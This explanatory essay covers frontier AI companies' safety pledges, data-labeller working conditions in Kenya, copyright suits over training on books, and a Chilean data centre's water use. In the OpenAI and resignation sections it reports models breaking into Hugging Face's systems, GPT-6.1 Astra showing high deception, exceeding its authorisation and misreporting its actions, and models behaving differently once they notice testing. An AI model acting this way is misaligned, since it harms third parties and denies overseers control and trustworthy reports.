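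The roadmap has constrained Anthropic only mildly so far. By 2 April the company had met two of the roadmap's goals, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on data retention. A company can launch a project in five weeks without making anything safer, but Anthropic did replace the goal about research projects with more detailed ones.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by July 2026, when the current version was 3.3, dated 26 May. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit, as any company can. It also defined AI dramatically speeding up AI research as a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. A doubling in overall progress is probably harder to reach. Version 3.2 is a more solid improvement because it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of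 Anthropic's directors, ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly redrew the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic argues in the new policy that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

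In its announcement, Anthropic added that it had been hard to tell whether models had crossed the thresholds. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies are also so slow that more powerful models come out before the results do.

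Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report from the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made ASL-4 easy to meet by defining it loosely, and it deserves some credit for openly rewriting the policy instead.

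Critics answer that a promise a company drops under competition never constrained it. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a rule about pausing only matters when a pause would hurt the company. Anthropic's own account partly supports them. The company writes that it recognised from the beginning it would probably not manage the highest levels alone, and that it hoped governments would be helping by the time it got there, which they were not. The timing also looks bad. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest models had crossed a threshold for automating entry-level AI research, although it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not.

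Still, "never" goes too far, because the policy did make Anthropic build the ASL-3 safeguards, at what it calls a reasonable cost. A fairer criticism is that Anthropic kept the promise while it was easy to keep and removed it before that became hard. Anthropic therefore revised its policy rather than breaking a promise, though that may be little comfort to someone who joined the company because of the old rule. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told *Time* that he liked the new reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow slowly without ever setting off an alarm.

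The disagreement is about whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other companies more careful. Anthropic can cite the frameworks that others copied from it. But companies can also follow each other in lowering their standards. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company reserves that right, the least careful one sets the standard, which is the outcome Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

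### OpenAI holds back a model

OpenAI then slowed down by itself, which Anthropic's argument suggests would be futile. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It wrote that it held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

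Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, and that the company had stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Anthropic, which had given up its promise to pause six months earlier, maintained that its existing safeguards gave it no reason to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

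On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do and the other of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

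OpenAI had growing losses, a launch date and a finished model that it had described as state of the art, but it gave up the launch because of a test result. This is the best evidence in the record that a safety policy can stop a frontier company from selling something. It does not fit well with Hao's picture of a company that always puts growth first.

This decision is limited evidence of restraint. OpenAI wrote the tests, ran them and decided what counted as failing. It confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. A scandal over rogue models was already damaging the company, so caution was also in its commercial interest. The delay was short, too. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). But a two-week pause and a cancelled launch show that a company can stop briefly and still compete. They are much weaker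 evidence about the long pause that Anthropic's 2023 policy might have required.

### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checks 16 companies against the same list of commitments, so its findings don't rest on single cases that either side could pick to suit its argument. From July 2023, the companies had signed up to eight commitments, including testing models before release, sharing information about risks and guarding their models against theft. The paper turns these into a detailed rubric and scores each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

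The companies scored 52% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83%. They did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a model. The average for that was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection a company had promised. The company may still have guarded its models, since companies have some good reasons to keep quiet about security. So the study measures how far the public can check the commitments more than how far the companies kept them. The compute pledge was also not one of the eight commitments, so OpenAI could come first a year after closing the Superalignment team.

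The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades companies' safety practices regardless of what they have promised. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators, which eight independent experts used to grade eight companies in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five (xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies) got a D or slightly worse. No company did better than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI smarter than people.

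These grades are expert opinions, and the institute that chose the questions wants governments to prohibit superintelligence for now. Even so, both exercises found large differences between the companies, which weakens claims that treat "the industry" as a single actor. The panel graded Anthropic while its promise to pause was still in force, and OpenAI before it shelved a model, so the gap between the two companies may be different now.

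### Two resignations and the replies

Two people who had seen the pledges from inside the companies resigned in the autumn of 2026. One was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of training. When he left Anthropic on 8 September, he wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. Researchers could see the dangers and carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped.

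Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in his own name that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) adds that he considered current models low-risk.

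Hubinger's reply weakens the case against one company pausing alone. Anthropic says it must stay at the frontier partly so that it can do safety research there, and Hubinger, who leads much of that research, says it is not clearly on track. He was not admitting to a broken pledge, since Anthropic never promised to have such a plan by 2026.

David Robinson left OpenAI about a month later. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had worked there for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's policy. In an essay for the *Atlantic*, he praised his former colleagues but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection,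 so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

Robinson's essay appeared within a week of OpenAI shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. In it, he warned that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested and may behave differently once they are in use. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misbehaved in the tests. A model that behaved well only during testing would have passed, and OpenAI could have released it while fully following its framework.

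In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Outsiders can check at least some of this. OpenAI also said it was making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, but it gave no measure that outsiders could use to check that claim.

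## Low-paid data workers in Kenya and elsewhere

OpenAI's GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, wrote fluent English but was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks because it had learned from hundreds of billions of words of internet text. These remarks made it hard to sell, and OpenAI relied on the labellers at Sama's office in Nairobi to fix the problem. The labellers' pay and the effect of the work on them are central to the industry critics' case about labour.

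### How labelled examples make a filter

Cleaning OpenAI's training data by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades, according to Perrigo (2023) in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, the *Time* investigation that revealed the Sama contract. So OpenAI trained a classifier, a separate program that only sorts text into categories.

People first read tens of thousands of passages and label each one, for example as hate speech, sexual abuse or neither. The classifier learns to predict these labels much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word, and after enough examples it can score text that nobody has labelled. The company blocks any passage that scores above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold stops more abuse but also blocks more crime novels and medical advice.

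OpenAI built the filter into ChatGPT to catch bad answers before they reached users, and used the same work to help clean its models' training data. The examples had to include extreme material because a classifier learns poorly from examples unlike what it has to catch. Labelling them also took judgement, and one Sama worker asked OpenAI whether a story counted as sexual violence if a character seemed to start consenting partway through. The document Perrigo saw doesn't include an answer.

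### The Sama contract

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, and began sending passages in November 2021. Around three dozen workers worked in three teams covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Perrigo, who reviewed payslips and interviewed four of the workers, found that they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of that rate.

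The gap was not all profit. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered its infrastructure, staff benefits, and the salaries of team leaders and quality checkers. Sama also disputes much of what the workers said:

| | Workers' account | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | rare, and for some only in groups | individual or group sessions at any time |

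Sama would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74.

Mophat Okinyi's figure of 15,000 passages a month is far higher than any of these. Over 22 shifts, that is about 680 a shift, or one every 48 seconds. Since passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000, he could have kept up that pace only if most were short or he skimmed. Some of the difference may be because people had different jobs, as senior staff checked passages that others had already labelled. The true workload remains uncertain, but Sama could settle it by publishing its records.

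OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health care. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. If so, OpenAI knew which protections the work required and relied on Sama to provide them.

### What the reading did to people

Okinyi read thousands of descriptions of rape, child abuse and bestiality. He says he developed mental health problems and that his wife left him. In Hao's account, she told him he had changed and that she no longer understood him. Hao also describes Okinyi's brother Albert, a freelance writer who then lost work to ChatGPT.

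All four workers Perrigo interviewed described lasting mental scars, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Four people and Okinyi are a small sample, and those who suffered most may be the most likely to talk. The clinical evidence is better for a similar group, the people in Nairobi who reviewed images and videos for Facebook. The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. They were suing Meta, Facebook's owner, and had volunteered for the examination, so the figure does not give the rate among all moderators. But the diagnoses make the OpenAI workers' accounts easier to believe.

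Sama ended the OpenAI work in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. The companies' relationship had broken down over a second OpenAI project, in which Sama collected 1,400 sexual and violent images for $787.50. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories of images after the work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse and had not opened the files. But four workers said managers told them the work ended because of bad publicity from an earlier *Time* article about Sama's Facebook moderators.

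Not all the workers wanted to be taken off this work. One recalled that when managers said they wanted to spare them explicit content, the workers answered that the work was "a way to provide for our families". Most moved to projects without the $70 monthly bonus for handling such content, and others lost their jobs.

### Was it a good job by local standards?

That reaction supports the economic objection to Hao's argument, that a bad job can still be better than the alternatives. Sama defended its pay on these grounds. Condia quotes the company as saying that it paid 26,600 to 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323) a month, and that this was more than double Kenya's minimum wage and well above a living wage.

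Sama and the workers disagree about pay, but their monthly figures are close. Three employees told Perrigo that junior labellers had a basic salary of 21,000 shillings, about $170. With the $70 bonus, they earned around $240, which is within Sama's range.

The comparison with the minimum wage is less convincing, because Kenya has no single minimum. A receptionist in Nairobi was entitled to at least $1.52 an hour at the time, more than the $1.32 that a junior labeller could expect to take home. But the $1.32 is after tax, and minimum wages are normally set before tax, so the difference was probably smaller. Sama also said that an equivalent American wage would be $30 to $45 an hour, which is hard to believe because the job paid roughly what a receptionist earned.

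So the pay was ordinary for entry-level office work in Nairobi and could be a clear improvement for someone without a job. The objection is right about the pay, but it leaves out what the workers knew when they accepted the job. Okinyi and three colleagues later petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama, and wrote that their contracts "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job". A bonus for reading about child abuse is fair only if people know beforehand what they will read and can stop if it makes them ill.

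Workers also had little power to ask for more. Former Sama workers told CBS News that managers pushed them to finish projects faster than the clients required, which Sama denies. If a six-month project ended after three months, workers could lose the other three months' pay. One of them, Naftali Wambalo, said their reward for speed was a bottle of soda and two pieces of fried chicken.

Better pay would have cost OpenAI very little. Doubling the wages of three dozen workers earning $240 a month would have added roughly $9,000 or $10,000 a month. By January 2023, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion. It did not set the wages, but it could have written a minimum into the contract. This seems to me the critics' best argument about pay, and it holds even if every worker was better off with the job than without it.

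### Venezuela, Colombia and Uganda

Many of the people Hao met in South America lacked the employer, office and monthly salary that Sama's workers had. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who had moved to Colombia, labelled data from home through Appen, the firm where Bishop worked. Tasks appeared on the platform at unpredictable hours, and other workers could claim them first. Fuentes stopped going out on weekdays after she missed a well-paid task while out for a walk.

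Hao also reports that Scale AI, an American data firm, recruited heavily in Venezuela during the country's economic collapse and then cut workers' pay. The workers had no contract guaranteeing their rate and no manager to complain to. Dessewffy is right that Scale did not cause the collapse, but a firm that raises pay to attract desperate people and lowers it once they depend on the work is taking advantage of their dependence.

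*Feeding the Machine* covers more kinds of work. Muldoon, Graham and Cant drew on hundreds of interviews and more than a decade of fieldwork, and built each chapter around one person. Anita, in the Ugandan city of Gulu, earns just over a dollar an hour watching footage of drivers for lapses in attention, so that a car company can train a system to detect them. Mercy, a moderator in Nairobi, opened a video of a fatal car crash and recognised the victim as her grandfather.

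The book conveys well how a working day feels and why people stay, but it cannot show how common such days are because the authors did not draw a random sample. They say pay is low because outsourcing firms compete for a few large clients, who can take the work to another country. This explanation puts more of the responsibility on the clients than on managers in Nairobi or Gulu.

### Checking the claim to be ethical

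Sama calls itself an "ethical AI" company and says it has helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. In 2023 it invited Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford, to inspect its East African operations. Graham directs Fairwork, so its findings and the book's are not fully independent.

Fairwork awards up to ten points for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It initially gave Sama none. Sama then supplied more evidence and made 24 changes or commitments, which raised its score to five. In the follow-up, Fairwork (2025) gave Sama three.

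The fall does not mean that conditions got worse. Fairwork found some improvements, but this time it counted only changes that Sama had put into practice, and it could not confirm seven of the 24. Its evidence is also limited because Sama took part but refused to allow access to its sites or a survey of all staff, so Fairwork interviewed 32 workers it found largely through unions, workers' groups and social media.

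Sama paid more than the legal minimum, and on time. Its lowest salary in Kenya rose to 30,805 shillings a month (about $238) in August 2025. Sama says it bases this salary on an established method for calculating a living wage, but Fairwork found that Sama had left workers' dependents out of the cost of food. Living-wage estimates that include a family are higher.

None of Sama's workers had a permanent contract, even those who had worked there for years. Between contracts, Sama put workers on "the bench", where they waited unpaid, hoping for another project. Several told Fairwork that this made them afraid to complain. Sama has adopted a policy that protects the right to join a union, but one worker said free speech existed "on paper but not in practice".

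### The Kenyan lawsuits

The main court cases concern Facebook moderators, not the people who labelled text for OpenAI. They matter to AI companies because they are about whether a client is responsible for its contractor's employees.

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook content at Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental-health support and union busting. In March 2023 more than 180 other moderators sued after Sama closed its moderation centre. Nothias reports in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that they claimed Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

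Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. A judge disagreed in an interim ruling and called Meta their "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's software to do their work. Mediation failed later that year, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal refused to stop either case. The Star's *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) reports Sama's position that it always obeyed Kenyan law and provided mental-health services.

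The court has since joined the two cases. On 22 April 2026 it ordered a Meta director and several people who had given statements for Sama to face cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The trial did not yet have a date. Four years after Motaung sued, the moderators had won the right to bring Meta to court, but there was still no final judgment on how Meta had treated them.

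Another 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni). In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, called for compensation and stricter rules on outsourcing, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026). Kenya's parliament has considered a bill that Fairwork warns could limit outsourcing firms' liability for abuses, and 35 workers went to court to challenge it.

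### Organising, and the risk of losing the work

In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed a union that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* describes as Africa's first for content moderators. Okinyi helped to start it and became its chairperson, and membership later passed 400. Kenyan workers have also set up the Data Labelers Association for people who prepare data for AI. Sama had still not recognised any independent workers' body when Fairwork finished its assessment in October 2025.

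A union in one country has limited power over a client that can leave. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta. That was about a third of the Kenyan workforce that Fairwork had counted. Critics can cite the layoffs to show how insecure the work is, and Sama's defenders to show how many people needed it.

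### How typical the Kenyan case is

Nobody has a reliable count of data workers, partly because companies rarely name their contractors and many people label data only now and then. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people do gig work online, but that figure includes designers, translators and programmers. A 404 Media reporter who visited Nairobi found that nearly everyone he spoke to had done data work or knew someone who had, which suggests it is common there.

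The OpenAI contract was small and short, and its content was unusual. Most labelling is closer to Anita's work, which is tedious but seldom traumatic. In pay and security, though, Sama may be better than much of the industry, since it gives staff written contracts and gives most of them health insurance, while platform workers like Fuentes get neither. The complaint about low pay is therefore easier to generalise than the complaint about trauma. Columbia Journalism Review cites similar findings by the *Washington Post*, which quoted one worker as saying that none of the industry's big budgets were "trickling down to us".

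Some newer data work pays better. Once models could write competent prose, companies needed lawyers, doctors and programmers to set the models harder problems and mark the answers. Mercor, an American firm that recruits such people, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors, who earned over $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day between them. The hourly rate is roughly 40 to 65 times the $1.32 to $2 that Perrigo found OpenAI's labellers in Nairobi took home. But Mercor's figures work out at only about 35 minutes of paid work per contractor per day, so most of these experts cannot be living on it either.

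## Books and other works used as training data without permission

AI companies paid nothing to most of the people whose writing their models learned from. Authors and publishers have sued over this, and the lawsuits forced companies to hand over internal messages about where their data came from. Much of what the public knows comes from two June 2025 rulings by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* and *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

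### Why developers want books, and how they got them

Most training text comes from the web. About two-thirds of the data for Meta's first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk and gives them away. Web text varies widely in quality, and most of it is short. Books are usually well written and stay consistent over hundreds of pages, which helps a model learn to handle long documents. One Meta employee called books the "best resources we can think of".

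Developers also need many books. Even if books were a small share of the training data, Anthropic would have needed hundreds of thousands for each model. It could have hired writers to produce good examples and run more training instead of using books, but that would have cost more.

In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate site, and a year later the company added two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog".

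Anthropic later became uneasy about training on pirated books. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent major publishers an email or two about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept the scans along with the pirated files.

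Meta tried harder to pay for books. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but the right to license books for AI training mostly belonged to individual authors, not publishers, and only one publisher named a price. Meta had already downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to see whether its books were useful. In spring 2023, after the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on them. It gave up on licensing after confirming that LibGen already held most of the books that certain publishers were offering.

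### What the companies told the public

When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it said all the training data came from "publicly available sources". These included LibGen, a pirate library. Anyone can download LibGen, so the phrase was literally defensible, but few readers would have guessed that it covered pirated books. OpenAI said in 2020 that GPT-3 was trained partly on two collections called Books1 and Books2, but did not say what was in them. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed nothing about its data, citing competition and safety.

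Anthropic was more specific when it settled the *Bartz* case, representing that no part of LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror was in the training data of any model it had released commercially, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The judge, William Alsup, had found that Anthropic trained models on portions of both. Both can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially. But the statement, as the Guild reports it, doesn't cover Books3, which Anthropic also used in training. Alsup complained that Anthropic had handed over a spreadsheet of what went into each model and then taken it back, so outsiders still can't check the statement. The news agency AP (2026) reported without qualification that Anthropic had used pirated books to train Claude, which is more than the public record establishes for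 the versions customers used.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Fair use is a US legal doctrine that permits some copying of copyrighted works without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose and does not just replace the original.

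Andrea Bartz, a novelist, and two nonfiction writers sued Anthropic in August 2024. On 23 June 2025 Alsup gave a different answer for each thing Anthropic had done with their books:

- Training on them was fair use, and "exceedingly transformative". He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.
- Scanning the books it had bought was also fair, since each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic had paid for.
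- Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair. Anthropic could have bought the books, and it kept the files whether or not it ever trained on them.

The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup wrote that the case would be different if Claude had done so.

That left a trial over the pirated library. A jury can award up to $150,000 for each work a company copied wilfully. The eventual list had 482,460 works, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

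Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement comes to $3,109 for each listed work, or $2,899 after lawyers' fees, which the judge cut to about $101.56 million. But the money is divided only among works that are claimed. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3% of those listed, which raises the payment to about $3,175 per work before administrative costs. An author who splits the money evenly with a publisher would get a little under $1,600. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals.

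The sum is about four times the $750 legal minimum and far more than the price of a copy of the book. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. In return, authors gave up only their claims over Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the listed works. They can still sue over future copying or anything Claude writes.

But the settlement paid for the pirating of books, not for training on them. Under Alsup's ruling, a company can buy a used paperback for a few dollars, scan it and train a model on it without owing anything to the author, who also earns no royalty on the used sale. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review that ruling.

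### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's decision, his fellow judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a suit brought by thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz. But Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances", and that companies would generally need to pay.

Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training is highly transformative, but gave more weight to its effect on the market. A model trained on biographies can generate endless biographies. Chhabria thought Robert Caro's volumes on Lyndon Johnson would still sell, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson would lose sales, and fewer people would then write them. Lawyers call this theory market dilution. He rejected Alsup's schoolchildren comparison because one person with a chatbot can produce countless competing works with little effort.

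The authors lost because they had barely argued this and offered no evidence for it. They relied instead on two claims that Chhabria called "clear losers". One was that Llama could reproduce their books, but no test got it to reproduce more than about 50 words. The other was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training, which assumes they had a right to those fees.

The plaintiffs lost because they failed to prove harm, which is an ordinary way to lose a lawsuit, so the Authors Guild (2025) understated Meta's victory by calling it procedural. But the ruling binds only the thirteen authors who sued, and it shows future plaintiffs what evidence to bring.

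The judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria thought a court should judge the downloads by their final purpose, which was training. If Chhabria had heard the *Bartz* case, Anthropic might have had a better defence for downloading the files it trained on, but a weaker one for the training itself.

### The ROSS ruling

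On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on copying for AI training. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that closed in 2021, had built a search engine for lawyers. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 practice questions and answers to train the search engine. They based many of the questions on headnotes, which are short summaries of court opinions written by editors at the legal database Westlaw. The court found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

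Westlaw used its headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a rival product that did the same, though ROSS's customers never saw the headnotes. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court therefore considered the use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its training questions from about ten million free court opinions, and the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

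The ruling does not settle the cases about chatbots. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) noted that ROSS's system was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing opinions. ROSS therefore could not use the chatbot developers' main defence, that their models create something new. But Madigan (2026), writing for a rights holders' group, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning applies to generative AI too. It probably applies best where a chatbot does the same job as its source, such as telling people the news, and less well to novels, which have less in common with a general-purpose chatbot.

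### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The largest test is in New York, where the Third Circuit's ruling is not binding. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen similar cases to one judge, Sidney Stein. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

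Both sides have asked Stein to decide on fair use without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November 2026, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reports that the two sides had filed their last arguments by 24 November, but that Stein had not yet set a hearing.

OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them. The *Times*'s complaint included examples of GPT-4 repeating long passages of the newspaper's articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had designed its prompts to produce that result. The authors suing Anthropic did not allege that its models repeated their books in this way, so even a judge who agreed with Alsup about training could rule differently in the *Times* case.

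The outside briefs also disagree about whether companies could have paid for licences. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls licensing at the scale of the internet impossible and market dilution speculative. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, replies that a robust market for such licences already exists. Meta's failed negotiations support Sag. But administrators of the Anthropic settlement reached the rights holders for 99.5% of nearly half a million books, so it is hard to call licensing impossible for books, though finding the owner of every web page would be far harder.

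### Consent and competition

The critics have a moral objection that doesn't depend on how Stein rules: companies took people's work without asking and used it to build a product that competes with them. Two examples are the voice actor in *Feeding the Machine*, who competes with a synthetic voice, and Mophat Okinyi's brother, who lost writing work to ChatGPT.

The developers' comparison of training to human learning is a fairly strong reply to the objection about consent. Writers learn from other people's books without owing a fee each time they draw on one, and Alsup called the idea of such a fee "unthinkable". Requiring permission to learn from published work would also restrict a great deal of research unrelated to chatbots.

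The comparison with human readers is a much weaker answer to the objection about competition. A person who learns to write from library books becomes one more writer, while a company that trains a model can supply writing to millions of customers at once. Anthropic valued the authors' books because its customers wanted Claude to write as well as those authors. The comparison also doesn't excuse piracy, since readers are supposed to buy their books or borrow them from someone who did.

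Developers also warn that having to pay for these works would stop the technology's development. Chhabria called that "ridiculous", and Meta's own forecasts support him. The company expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.

### Whether more copyright would help creators

Industry critics agree that creators are treated unfairly, but they disagree about copyright. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna call training on people's work without permission theft. They reject the comparison with a human reader because they think a chatbot understands nothing and only recombines what people wrote. Alsup also wrote that Anthropic "stole" books, but he meant the downloads and considered the training lawful.

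Doctorow, a novelist who makes his living from copyright, thinks training is not infringement and should not become so. He argues that training involves measuring features of published works, as search engines and researchers also do, and that a ban would hurt them too. He also doubts that creators would receive the money from a new right. Copyright has expanded for decades while creators' share of the income has shrunk, because a few publishers, studios and record labels can require creators to sign over any new right to get a contract. He compares giving creators more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money. He would rather strengthen creators' power to bargain together and keep the US rule that purely machine-made work cannot be copyrighted, which gives studios a reason to keep hiring people.

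Court records show Meta found that authors, not publishers, usually held the right to license books for training, so authors would have something to sell if courts required licences. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book for a three-year AI licence, which they could refuse. This is evidence against Doctorow's view, at least for books already in print. He could still be right about new contracts, because a publisher that knows what the right is worth can refuse to publish an author's next book unless the author signs it over.

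## A Chilean data centre's water use, and a book's error

AI companies run their chips in data centres, where almost all the electricity turns into heat that the owner has to remove, often with water. Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that companies build these centres at the expense of places that are poor or short of water. Her main example is a Google project in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in Santiago, Chile. She overstated the project's water use relative to the town's by a factor of a thousand. The figures behind the mistake are public, as are those of the critic who caught it.

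### What Google proposed

Google applied for environmental approval for the data centre in July 2019. MOSACAT, a community group that campaigns over water and land, read the 347-page filing and found that the centre could use 169 litres of water a second. Chile was then nine years into a severe drought. Google planned to use cooling towers, in which water heated by the servers meets moving air. Some of the water evaporates and carries heat away, so the operator has to keep replacing it.

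Regulators approved the project in February 2020, and the municipality and a group of residents went to court. Hao writes that Google would have taken drinking water directly from the town's public supply. According to the judgment of the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), an environmental court in Santiago, Google would instead have pumped groundwater from three wells on its own site, using water rights it already held. Hao's later correction did not address the source of the water.

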